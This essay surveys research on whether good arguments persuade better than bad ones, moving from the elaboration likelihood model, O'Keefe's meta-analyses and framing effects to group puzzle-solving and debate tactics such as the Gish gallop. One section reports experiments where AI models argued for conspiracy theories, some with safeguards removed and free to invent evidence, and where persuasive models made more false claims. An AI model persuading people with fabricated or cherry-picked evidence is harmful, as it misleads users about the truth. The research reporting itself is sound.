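One solution is to assess the arguments by a standard that doesn't depend on an audience. Van Enschot-van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken (2002), in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments*, did this for eighteen of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments about the exam. Two judges applied a list of critical questions for each type of argument. For an explanation, for example, they asked whether something else could plausibly have caused the effect. About 90 per cent of the answers for the strong arguments were favourable and 3 per cent unfavourable, against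 71 and 25 per cent for the weak ones. The arguments chosen as strong in the pretests were therefore also better by this standard.

Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments were better than their weak ones in two ways, but audiences may have noticed only one. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz distinguished how probable a proposal's consequences are from how desirable they are. Their participants saw a difference between the strong and weak arguments only in desirability. One weak argument was that the proposed exam would make students more anxious. A student who turns against the exam after hearing this is responding to a reason to oppose it, not to a flaw in anyone's reasoning.

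Studies other than the exam studies have the same problem. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, examined the weak arguments that researchers had used in their studies. Some described less attractive benefits than the strong arguments did. Others mentioned consequences that were irrelevant to the participants, or even undesirable consequences, which were in effect arguments for the other side.

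Van Enschot-van Dijk and colleagues ran an experiment that kept the promised benefits of a proposal the same and varied only the quality of the evidence for them. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read about a proposed oral exam. Both versions said that grades had risen by 34 per cent at a university that introduced the exam, but the weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. In the strong version, the Ministry of Education said that the exam improved teaching, while in the weak version a teacher said that it improved his or her own teaching. The strong version also cited starting salaries at two universities, while the weak version cited those at a single hotel and catering school.

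The flaws made no significant difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who expected to face the exam. Half the students had read the flawed version, yet only two of the 302 thoughts that all the students listed after reading discussed the flaws. The result for attitudes is weaker evidence, because with fifteen students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

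Some researchers still equate convincingness with quality. In *Predicting Convincingness in Political Speech*, Verma, Marreddy and Mehler (2026) trained language models on pairs of evidence statements labeled to show which was better, then applied the most suitable model to speeches from the 2020 US presidential campaign. They describe its output as both argument quality and persuasiveness. Researchers may be able to use such a model to predict what people will find convincing, but they can't use it to measure how often convincing arguments are good.

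### O'Keefe's meta-analyses

Other experiments avoid the pretest problem by varying something a speaker plainly does or doesn't do, such as naming a source. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe (2002) compiled meta-analyses of these experiments. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the average size of an effect. O'Keefe asked whether speakers persuade fewer people when they follow practices that theories of argument recommend.

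The correlations in the table can range from −1 to 1, and a positive one means the practice made a message more persuasive. The last column converts each correlation into percentages, assuming that half of all listeners are persuaded overall.

| What the speaker does | Studies | Average correlation | Persuaded with the practice, and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the overall conclusion | 17 | .10 | 55%, 45% |
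| Makes the conclusion more specific | 18 | .10 | 55%, 45% |
| Names the sources of information | 13 | .07 | 53.5%, 46.5% |
| Spells out the supporting argument more fully | 18 | .14 | 57%, 43% |
| Raises objections and refutes them | 42 | .08 | 54%, 46% |
| Mentions objections without refuting them | 65 | −.05 | 47.5%, 52.5% |

In the last two rows, the comparison is a message that ignores objections. *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment by Allen and colleagues, found the same order of effectiveness across 17 messages: refuting objections worked best, ignoring them came second, and mentioning them without answering them came last.

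The fears about responsible argument therefore look mostly wrong. Stating the conclusion helped just as much when the audience initially opposed it, and less educated listeners responded the same way as better educated ones. The result for sources is narrower, since most of those studies named sources that people would probably respect. O'Keefe does not claim that arguing responsibly always helps persuade people, or that dubious tactics never work.

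These practices make an argument clearer and easier to check, but a speaker can follow all of them in support of a false conclusion. The advocate who describes only the three favourable studies out of ten can state her conclusion, name her sources, explain each of the three fully and refute a weak objection. The experiments suggest that audiences reward this openness, but they don't show that audiences notice what she left out.

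The negative result in the last row is also more troubling than O'Keefe suggests. He treats mentioning an objection without refuting it as a way of evading the duty to defend one's view. But some objections have no good answer, and a speaker who admits this gives listeners evidence that a cleverer advocate would hide. On average, such a speaker persuades slightly fewer people than one who doesn't mention the objection. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the ChangeMyView data, in which replies that conceded something did better, because those replies could concede a point and still argue against the poster's conclusion.

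### Small and unreliable effects

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) later reviewed meta-analyses of thirty choices persuaders face, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median of the thirty average correlations was about .10. Average effects this small can still matter in a close election, but they are also weak enough that the worse argument can easily win.

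The 2021 review is consistent with the averages in O'Keefe's earlier work. For conclusions, sources and fuller support, it used the same numbers of studies from his reviews and got almost the same correlations. It found no average difference between messages that discuss objections and messages that ignore them, but only because it combined the 42 studies in which speakers refuted the objections with the 65 in which they did not.

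It added an estimate of how much the effects vary. A 95 per cent prediction interval gives the range in which the result of a similar new study would probably fall. The interval for stating the conclusion runs from −.19 to .37. If the effects follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that leaving the conclusion out would work better in the next study. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values. Strong arguments had an average advantage of .19 over weak ones, but the interval still ran from −.08 to .44.

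Only two choices had intervals entirely above zero. One was giving more evidence, with an average of .23. Listeners may be responding rationally to better support, but they may also be using the amount of evidence as a cue. Discussing an earlier experiment that compared two arguments with six, Petty and colleagues pointed out that listeners can notice that a speaker has many arguments without thinking about any of them.

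The other was a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe, with an average effect of .29. In a well-known version, a door-to-door seller gives a price as 300 pennies, then says that this is three dollars and a bargain. The buyer learns nothing from the confusing price about whether the product is worth three dollars. Reminding people that they are free to refuse a request had an average effect of .18, slightly more than the .14 for spelling out an argument. A speaker can therefore gain about as much from a device unrelated to the truth of a claim as from explaining the claim properly, although these averages come from different experiments with different aims and so do not prove that tricks work better than reasons.

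O'Keefe and Hoeken checked whether conditions such as the kind of audience made the effects larger or steadier. Even under the most favourable condition for each choice, the typical correlation rose by only about .06. They warn that the averages may be too high if researchers were less likely to report small effects. The studies were also small. Reliably detecting a correlation of .10 takes about 780 participants, but the median study had 161. A typical experiment used a single pair of messages, so it is hard to know whether its result would hold for other messages of the same kind.

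### Wording that changes the outcome

In *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006), O'Keefe examined cases in which the persuasive choice may differ from the responsible one. People think better of an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. The odds are the same, so a patient whose decision depends on the wording is responding to more than the odds. A surgeon could give both figures, but O'Keefe noted that there was little evidence on whether this cancels the effect.

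O'Keefe compares this with a choice of wording that seems harmless. A doctor can tell a patient that taking her blood pressure medicine will probably let her play with her grandchildren (a gain frame), or that not taking it may mean she won't (a loss frame). Both give the same reason to take the medicine. But if one would persuade her and the other wouldn't, the phrasing has influenced her without her knowing it. People have traditionally worried about fallacies for much the same reason, so he wonders whether any device of wording that affects persuasiveness can be innocent.

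Some changes in wording must be legitimate ways to make an argument more persuasive, or even good explanations would be suspect. A speaker who states a conclusion clearly persuades more people than one who leaves it vague, and nobody should object if the vague version had merely failed to get the argument across. The test is whether the wording brings listeners closer to the degree of confidence that the evidence supports. Clear wording can do this for a good argument, while frightening wording may move listeners further from that level of confidence, even if every word is true.

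Two phrasings may also give a listener different information. "If you wear sunscreen, you can avoid skin cancer" and "if you don't wear sunscreen, you may get skin cancer" are not logically equivalent, as O'Keefe acknowledges, because someone might believe they will get cancer either way. Even when two phrasings are equivalent, the speaker's choice between them can be informative. Suppose surgeons who are optimistic about an operation quote the survival rate in 80 per cent of cases, and worried surgeons do so in only 40 per cent. Hearing the survival rate is then evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, that the surgeon is optimistic, so a patient can reasonably take some comfort from it.

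This defence fails when the speaker is a committed advocate. A debater with an assigned side will choose whichever figure sounds better for that side, whatever the truth is, so the choice gives listeners no evidence about the truth. Listeners who react to it as they would to a surgeon's candid remark will be misled.

The order of the evidence can also matter. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,124 participants, in which supporters of homeopathy read about individual studies in its favour and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, those who read about the favourable studies first were more likely to end up saying that homeopathy doesn't work. Between the two readings, participants rated how much they trusted research on homeopathy. Those who had just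 read about the favourable studies and expressed trust in the research may have found the consensus harder to dismiss. In the third experiment, the order made no such difference when the researchers left out that rating. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever piece of evidence comes first, unless the order itself carries information. Reading about the favourable studies first moved people towards the truth, but apparently through a wish to be consistent as well as through the evidence.

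Whether a message is framed as a gain or a loss seems to matter less than O'Keefe's example might suggest. He tentatively reported that loss frames worked better for encouraging women to check for breast cancer. But across the 165 studies in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, the average difference between gain and loss frames was .02 and not statistically significant. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), a set of meta-analyses of how strongly people resist a message that seems to push them, found no significant difference between the two frames across twelve studies. Individual messages can still differ in their effects, and these averages don't cover descriptions of an operation by its survival or death rate.

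Another of O'Keefe's cases concerns what a persuader leaves unsaid. Some evidence suggests that people overestimate the dangers of smoking and drinking, and that those who see more risk are less likely to smoke or drink. A health campaigner who corrected the mistake might therefore cause more people to smoke. The campaigner can instead rely on the audience's exaggerated fear without saying anything false. O'Keefe leaves open whether this is permissible. It may be, if it saves lives. But an appeal that depends on an exaggerated risk is not a rational argument, even if the speaker never states the exaggeration and the advice is good.

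### When better arguments have an advantage

The experiments are consistent with a loose positive relation between how rational an argument is and how persuasive it is. The relation is probably stronger when listeners care about the answer and have the time and knowledge to think about it. Distraction weakens it, and a speaker's style can strengthen or weaken it. Petty and colleagues describe another experiment in which rhetorical questions made people think more about a message when the topic mattered little to them, but disrupted their thinking when it mattered a lot.

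Motivation alone won't help if listeners miss the flaw, as most of the Nijmegen students apparently did. Yet people without training can judge arguments to some extent. When Schellens, Šorm and colleagues asked them to compare strong and weak arguments, rank others and explain their choices in interviews, the participants used criteria from informal logic. People who have to compare two arguments and justify their preference may notice a flaw they would miss in a single message. An opponent can also point out the flaw, for example by asking whether the tutorials, rather than the exam, raised the grades.

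O'Keefe observes that persuaders with good arguments should welcome close scrutiny, while those with poor arguments do better if the audience doesn't think too hard. A debate puts both kinds of speaker in front of the same audience, so how hard the audience thinks may depend on which speaker is better at directing its attention.

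## Whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones

Someone defending a true claim should usually have more good arguments to choose from than someone defending a false one. If audiences respond to good arguments at all, this should give the true side an edge. Aristotle argued in the *Rhetoric* that what is true and better is generally easier to prove and more persuasive, and that people have enough natural capacity for truth to reach it in most cases. When a court or assembly decided wrongly, he blamed the better side's advocates. But he allowed that even the most exact knowledge would not convince some audiences. He also wanted speakers to be able to argue both sides so that they could answer an opponent who argued unfairly.

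Scott Alexander, who stopped trusting his own judgement of pseudohistory, is more hopeful about argument in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for the side that is right. Violence is symmetric, because a punch hurts just as much when the person throwing it is wrong. He thinks storytelling is symmetric too. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker who got lung cancer, and tobacco companies can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the companies paid for. He assumes that if both hire good film-makers, the films will be equally convincing whatever the facts are.

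Alexander treats logic differently because, when done right, it can only prove true things. This is correct for sound arguments, but listeners often can't check whether an argument's premises are true. He also limits his claim to ideal conditions, which he says may never occur. He thinks even a debate with some chance of being productive needs two people who chose to take part, respect each other, stay on topic, accept that they might be wrong and have no crowd cheering them on. Judged debates rarely meet these conditions, partly because the debaters usually have to defend an assigned side.

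### Measuring the truth advantage

The truth advantage is the extra persuasive effect an advocate gets from arguing for the true side, other things equal. To measure it, an experimenter can have the same advocate argue for the true side with some listeners and for the false side with others:

truth advantage = average shift towards the truth when the advocate defends it − average shift towards the falsehood when the advocate defends that

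A comparison of true and false claims with other things equal requires an advocate with the same skill, time and freedom to make things up whichever side they argue. The two groups of listeners should be alike and start out undecided. Otherwise a win for the true side might only show that it had the better speaker or the friendlier audience.

The earlier example of ten studies of a reading method shows how a true claim could be easier to argue for. Suppose the method works, so each study has a 0.6 probability of favouring it. An advocate of the method can find at least three favourable studies with probability 0.99, and an opponent can find at least three unfavourable ones with probability 0.83. If each side has time to present only three, their cases will usually look equally strong. If listeners demanded six studies from each side, the advocate would have enough with probability 0.63 and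 the opponent with probability 0.17. But if speakers could invent studies without anyone noticing, both sides could always produce six and the advantage would disappear.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Good evidence helps the true side only if listeners can recognise it. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think listeners often can. According to their argumentative theory, the main function of human reasoning is to find reasons that will convince other people and to assess the reasons other people give.

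The theory predicts that people will produce and evaluate reasons very differently. Someone trying to convince others has little use for reasons against their own view. They can also start with a weak reason, since they can look for a better one if the listener objects. A listener loses out both by accepting bad reasons and by rejecting good ones. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber describe people as biased and lazy when they produce reasons, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate someone else's. Mercier concludes that reasoning goes better the more debate and disagreement there is, because people then spend more of their effort on evaluation.

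Edge's *The Argumentative Theory* states more starkly that reasoning evolved to help people win arguments, not to pursue the truth. That describes only the speaker's role. The theory also requires listeners who can tell good reasons from bad ones, because otherwise speakers would have no need to look for good ones.

The theory explains why a person thinking alone can get stuck on a wrong answer that a group would soon abandon. Its evolutionary claim is harder to test than its psychological one, because a rival theory that reasoning evolved to help groups pool knowledge would also predict that groups do better than individuals.

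### Groups solving logic puzzles

The best evidence for a truth advantage comes from puzzles. In a typical version of the Wason selection task, a participant sees four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and knows that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people choose A and 4. The correct answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. *Reasoning as a social competence* reports a success rate of about 10 per cent for people working alone.

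David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) had small groups discuss the task, and 70 to 80 per cent solved it. Later experiments found smaller but still large improvements, from 9 to 50 per cent in one and from 20 to 63 per cent in another. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies in which most people, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps.

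Groups may do better because the person with the right answer is also the most confident and the others give way, rather than because of good arguments. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They used other puzzles, including one in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 cents is the tempting answer.

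In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris each tried to solve three such problems and then read a short printed argument by an earlier participant, with nothing to show how confident its author had been. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. Students with the right answer who read an argument for a wrong one switched in none of 35 cases. This large gap may overstate how much easier it is to argue for the truth, because students who had solved a problem were probably harder to fool about it.

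A later pair of experiments comes closer to a fair comparison. In the puzzle they use, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married. When people who had given a wrong answer read the argument for yes alongside one for the usual wrong answer, 21 of 50 switched to yes. Trouche and colleagues then changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which does depend on whether Linda is married. The same argument, now a bad one, persuaded only 1 of 26. The wording was the same both times, so most of the people who switched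 must have been responding to the argument's logic.

Confidence mattered little in the main experiment with this puzzle, where the people surest of their wrong answer were no less likely to give it up. When 22 groups of Swiss students discussed the puzzle, the share of students with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 per cent. The right answer prevailed in all 11 groups where at least one member had found it alone, including five where a single student had to convince everyone else. In four of the 11, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues left out one group that had rejected the right answer because, in its view, "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, such as widowers.

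Many students also learned how to solve the puzzle, rather than just accepting the answer. Of the 55 whose groups got it right, 31 then solved two new versions alone, including one with a different answer. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that the right answer to a reasoning problem could spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

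People can also learn without arguing. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned just as much. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to the way auctions pool information and to the feedback participants got from their winnings. Losing money on a wrong answer gives people a reason to reconsider it even if nobody explains the mistake.

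### Answers that people can demonstrate

All these puzzles have an answer that one person can prove to another in a few sentences. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) called such problems intellective tasks, and set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

1. The group agrees on a system of rules, such as arithmetic, for judging answers.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem.
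3. Members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
4. Members who are right have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The truth advantage shrinks when one of these conditions fails. Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to French ten-year-olds. On two of them, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 discussions in which at least one child had found it beforehand. On the third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, it prevailed in only 8 of 13, and confident children often persuaded the others to accept a wrong answer. The children who had solved it understood why they were right, but may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. Adults can also defer to a confident partner who is wrong. In an earlier study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs worked on easy mathematics problems, and 7 of the 12 pairs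 whose more confident member was wrong adopted that member's answer.

Discussion can even make a group more likely to get a problem wrong. Iris Levin and Sara Druyan (1993) had schoolchildren discuss a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which they had probably never learned. More of them got it wrong afterwards. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the arguments for the wrong answer may have seemed better to children who didn't know the difference. If so, the children were reasonable to be persuaded, even though the answer was wrong.

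Few debate motions meet all four conditions. People arguing over an immigration policy may disagree about what counts as success, and even when they agree, they rarely have enough information between them to settle the matter.

### AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured the truth advantage on claims that listeners could not work out for themselves. In four experiments, 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, for example that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned an AI system to argue for or against the theory in a typed conversation,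 usually for five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments false and 2 per cent true, so the AI arguing against was nearly always on the true side.

This design deals with the weakness of the bat-and-ball experiment, because chance alone decided which undecided people heard which side. The first three experiments used versions of the same model, with these results:

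| How the AI could argue | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Truth advantage | False claims (for, against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 26.5%, 11.8% |
| Normal safeguards, free to invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 | 22.8%, 4.5% |
| Normal safeguards, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 | 5.9%, 4.0% |

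When the AI was free to invent evidence, the true side had no clear advantage. In the first experiment, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the sides runs from about −4 to +1 points, so a large average advantage is very unlikely. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8) and found the AI about equally unbiased whichever side it took. Costello and colleagues think that people cannot check facts during a conversation, so claims that merely look like facts persuade them as real facts would.

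The averages don't show that large changes of mind were more common towards disbelief than towards belief. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards disbelief, while only 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it moved that far towards belief. This may be a truth advantage for large changes of mind, but the scale could explain part of it. The average starting point was 55, which left more room to fall than to rise, and someone who began at 65 could move 40 points down but not up.

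Corrections also worked. After the conversation, the researchers warned everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had probably misled them. A second AI then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the participants had talked to any AI. But the conditions were very favourable, because the correction came within minutes, after an official warning, and from a system that had access to the original AI's instructions. People who encounter false claims elsewhere seldom get this kind of help.

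Telling the AI to use only accurate claims cut its effect when arguing for a theory to 4.6 points, but made little difference when it argued against one. Part of this drop came from the AI's behaviour rather than the listeners'. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI made little real attempt to, and often argued against the theory once it began laying out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the AI did, or would have done, as it was told, the truth advantage dropped from 6.4 points to 3.1, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. So an advocate who uses only accurate claims seems to persuade people less of a falsehood than of a truth, but perhaps not by much.

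An advocate for a false theory can still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. In all three experiments, most of the AI's claims in favour of the theories were accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, it raised belief in the theories by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. As with other selected evidence, checking each claim separately won't reveal what the speaker left out.

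In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when arguing against it, and neither effect was consistently larger. The fourth model usually would not promote the theories, and when the researchers told it to promote them, belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that favours the truth in this way, but the other three models did not.

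This experiment also asked people to write an imaginary social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The true side had a large advantage on this measure. Among people who heard the case against a theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. The three models that did argue for the theories increased willingness to post in favour by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a false story can damage their reputation. If that is right, a false argument may change what someone privately believes without leading them to argue for it in public. However, the experiment measured only what people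 said they would do, since nobody had to publish anything.

### More claims, more false claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the claims that persuade people are accurate. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Most of these issues have no agreed true side, so the study can't directly measure whether the true side is easier to argue for. But the researchers extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and had an AI system with web search rate each one for accuracy. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

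Claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, was the best predictor of persuasion. The researchers gave the models eight different instructions, including to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

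The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One of the most persuasive models made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate. When the researchers had a smaller group of models choose the reply that a second model predicted would be most persuasive, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

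Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that lying made the models more persuasive. When they told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not increase and, if anything, fell slightly. They also compared all the experimental conditions and found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

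These results suggest that the inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims. When the model above went from fewer than ten claims to 25, it made roughly twice as many accurate claims but several times as many inaccurate ones. A speaker who has to come up with 25 facts in a few minutes probably starts with well-known ones and then reaches for obscure or half-remembered ones. If the amount of evidence impresses listeners and they can't tell which claims are wrong, the speaker becomes both more persuasive and less accurate, even though true claims would have persuaded them just as well as the false ones.

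The test with fabricated information is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction added only 2.5 points of inaccuracy and so barely changed what listeners heard. It gives little idea of what a determined liar could achieve. The evidence also counts only against the claim that falsehoods are especially persuasive. It does not show that listeners penalise false claims. True claims would have an advantage only if listeners did that, or if false claims were harder to find.

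This may be why an accuracy rule made such a difference for the conspiracy theories. On a political issue, both sides can usually find plenty of supporting facts, so inventing more gains them little. A false conspiracy theory has fewer good facts behind it. An advocate who can make things up can invent the evidence one would expect if the theory were true, such as a leaked memo ordering the spraying, which would have an enormous likelihood ratio if it were real. An advocate limited to accurate claims has to use facts that fit the theory but are nearly as probable if it is false.

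### When the true side has an advantage

The true side does best when listeners can check an argument for themselves, as with the puzzle about Linda. When they can't, it helps if the speaker's own rules forbid false claims or someone else exposes them. None of these AI conversations included an opponent, as a judged debate would. An opponent who knows the subject might achieve some of what the correction did in Costello and colleagues' experiments, but without the official warning and in front of an audience that can't tell which speaker to trust.

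Discussion helps most when people disagree but have common incentives, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*. The students working on the Linda problem all wanted the right answer, and a student who changed her mind lost nothing. Debaters also disagree, but their incentives are opposed, so any benefit has to come from the judge's evaluation rather than from the debaters persuading each other.

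Finally, people defending a true claim need enough time to explain it. In a later essay, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander worries that debate can favour the wrong side when the easy arguments point one way and the harder ones point the other. His example is a proposal to pay members of Congress and cabinet secretaries $1 million a year. He thinks this would cost each American about $2 and would pay for itself if it led to even slightly better decisions. But he expects he would lose the argument on television, because an opponent could ask why he wants to make rich politicians richer while single mothers struggle on the minimum wage. Whether or not he is right about salaries, the same could happen to any true claim that takes longer to explain than to attack. More debate would then make matters worse unless the audience also got more time to think.

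## Techniques that win debates whether or not the speaker is right

Debaters gain an advantage when they make claims that take seconds to state and minutes to answer, whether or not the claims are true. Philosophers have been cataloguing many other such techniques since antiquity.

### Two classic catalogues

Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations*, from the fourth century BC, describes thirteen kinds of argument that look like refutations but are not. Six depend on language, for example by using one word in two senses. One of the other seven reverses a true statement, as in arguing that because rain makes the ground wet, it must have rained if the ground is wet.

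Aristotle thought misleading arguments work mainly because people are inexperienced. Speakers can't bring the things they are discussing into the room, so they use names instead, much as people once did sums with counters. An expert can easily cheat someone who is clumsy with counters, and a skilled arguer can do the same to someone who doesn't notice that one name stands for several things. Knowing the subject isn't enough protection. Aristotle observes that people who know no science often seem to refute scientists, because the scientists can't draw the distinctions that would expose the trick. He also lists some tactics: speaking at length, because people struggle to keep several things in view at once; speaking quickly, because they fall behind; and making an opponent angry, because anger makes people careless.

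In *The Art of Controversy* (also titled *The Art of Being Right*), an essay in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, the German philosopher describes 38 stratagems for winning arguments. He took several of them from Aristotle, who wrote more than two thousand years earlier. Schopenhauer compares disputing to fencing, since a fencing master doesn't ask which man was in the right when the duel began.

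Schopenhauer puts more of the blame on vanity. People hate to admit that they were wrong and their opponent right, so they keep defending a claim after they have begun to doubt it. He partly defends this persistence, because an objection that seems unanswerable may be mistaken, and the speaker may think of a good reply only later. It resembles Scott Alexander's refusal to give in to clever pseudohistory, and both also shut out good objections.

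Both philosophers relied on their own observations, and Schopenhauer's translator warns that much of the essay is ironic. Their catalogues show which tricks are possible, but not how often they work.

### Deceptive and truth-neutral techniques

Some techniques in the catalogues are legitimate. One of Schopenhauer's stratagems is to refute a generalization with a counterexample, such as citing the camel against "all ruminants have horns", which is valid logic. Other techniques are fair but have nothing to do with whether the speaker's claim is true.

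A technique is deceptive if it works by giving listeners a false belief about the subject or the argument. For example, they may wrongly believe that a word has kept its meaning, or that the speaker has proved something. A technique is truth-neutral if it helps a speaker on either side without creating a false belief. Speaking clearly and preparing replies to likely objections are truth-neutral.

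A rough test of a technique is whether it would still work if the speaker announced it. A debater who announced a change in what they meant by "honour" would fool nobody, but they could say they had prepared for their opponent's six most likely objections without losing any advantage. Schopenhauer wished that every trick had a short, obvious name, so that people could object as soon as someone used it.

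Techniques that work equally well for true and false claims can still make a debate's verdict a worse guide to the truth, because a debater who is much better at them may win while arguing for the wrong side, without doing anything unfair.

### Volume

The name "Gish gallop" comes from *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994), which advises scientists against debating creationists. Eugenie Scott ran the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that supports the teaching of evolution. Duane Gish was a prominent creationist who made one claim after another, in a format that let him speak for 45 minutes or an hour.

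In one of Scott's examples, a creationist takes one sentence to claim that, according to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, the fossil record doesn't support gradual evolution. The scientist then has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a famous scientist's opinion wouldn't settle the matter anyway. Scott says that even after several good answers, the audience is left thinking "Yeah, but" about the claims the scientist didn't reach.

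Equal speaking times put the person replying at a disadvantage when claims take longer to refute than to make. Suppose each debater speaks for seven minutes, making a claim takes 10 seconds and refuting one takes 40. The first speaker makes 42 claims. The second speaker can refute only 10 of them, which leaves her 20 seconds to make her own case. If the judge treats unanswered points as conceded, the other 32 claims stand.

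Giving both speakers more time doesn't help, because the share of claims the second speaker can answer is roughly the time it takes to make a claim divided by the time it takes to refute one. Here that share is a quarter. With fourteen minutes each, the first speaker makes 84 claims and the second rebuts 21, leaving 63 unanswered.

Making many arguments works because judges can't check every claim themselves, and under some judging rules they aren't supposed to try. *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, a talk by a former American high school debater, gives the example of an argument that communication is impossible, since every message needs a confirmation and every confirmation needs another. The debater never expected to win with it, but it took 30 seconds to read out, and a confused opponent might spend a minute answering it. A good team would say "obviously we can communicate" and move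 on after five seconds, so a practised opponent can gain time from the exchange instead of losing it.

Policy debaters also fit in more arguments by speaking very fast, which they call spreading. According to *Easy Listening* (2012), some reach 400 words a minute, although passive comprehension seems to have a limit of around 210. In an eight-minute speech, that is 3,200 words instead of 1,680. Opponents can keep up partly because the teams email each other their evidence and follow it on a screen. Fast delivery doesn't favor the side that is right or the side that is wrong when both teams have trained for it and the judge is used to it, but a newcomer may miss the argument that decides the round.

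The claims in a flood may be true. NCSE quotes Scott's more recent definition of the gallop, which covers information that is "accurate or not" as long as the opponent has no time to refute it. *Gish gallop*, an article on the history of the phrase, mentions a related tactic, "squid ink", in which every point is accurate and relevant. Some honest cases also need many points. The evidence for evolution comes from fossils, genetics, anatomy and other fields, and a biologist who listed it all would leave a creationist with too much to answer. The number of claims alone therefore doesn't show that a speaker is cheating. It matters more whether the speaker would defend each claim if asked, and whether the claims together make the case stronger.

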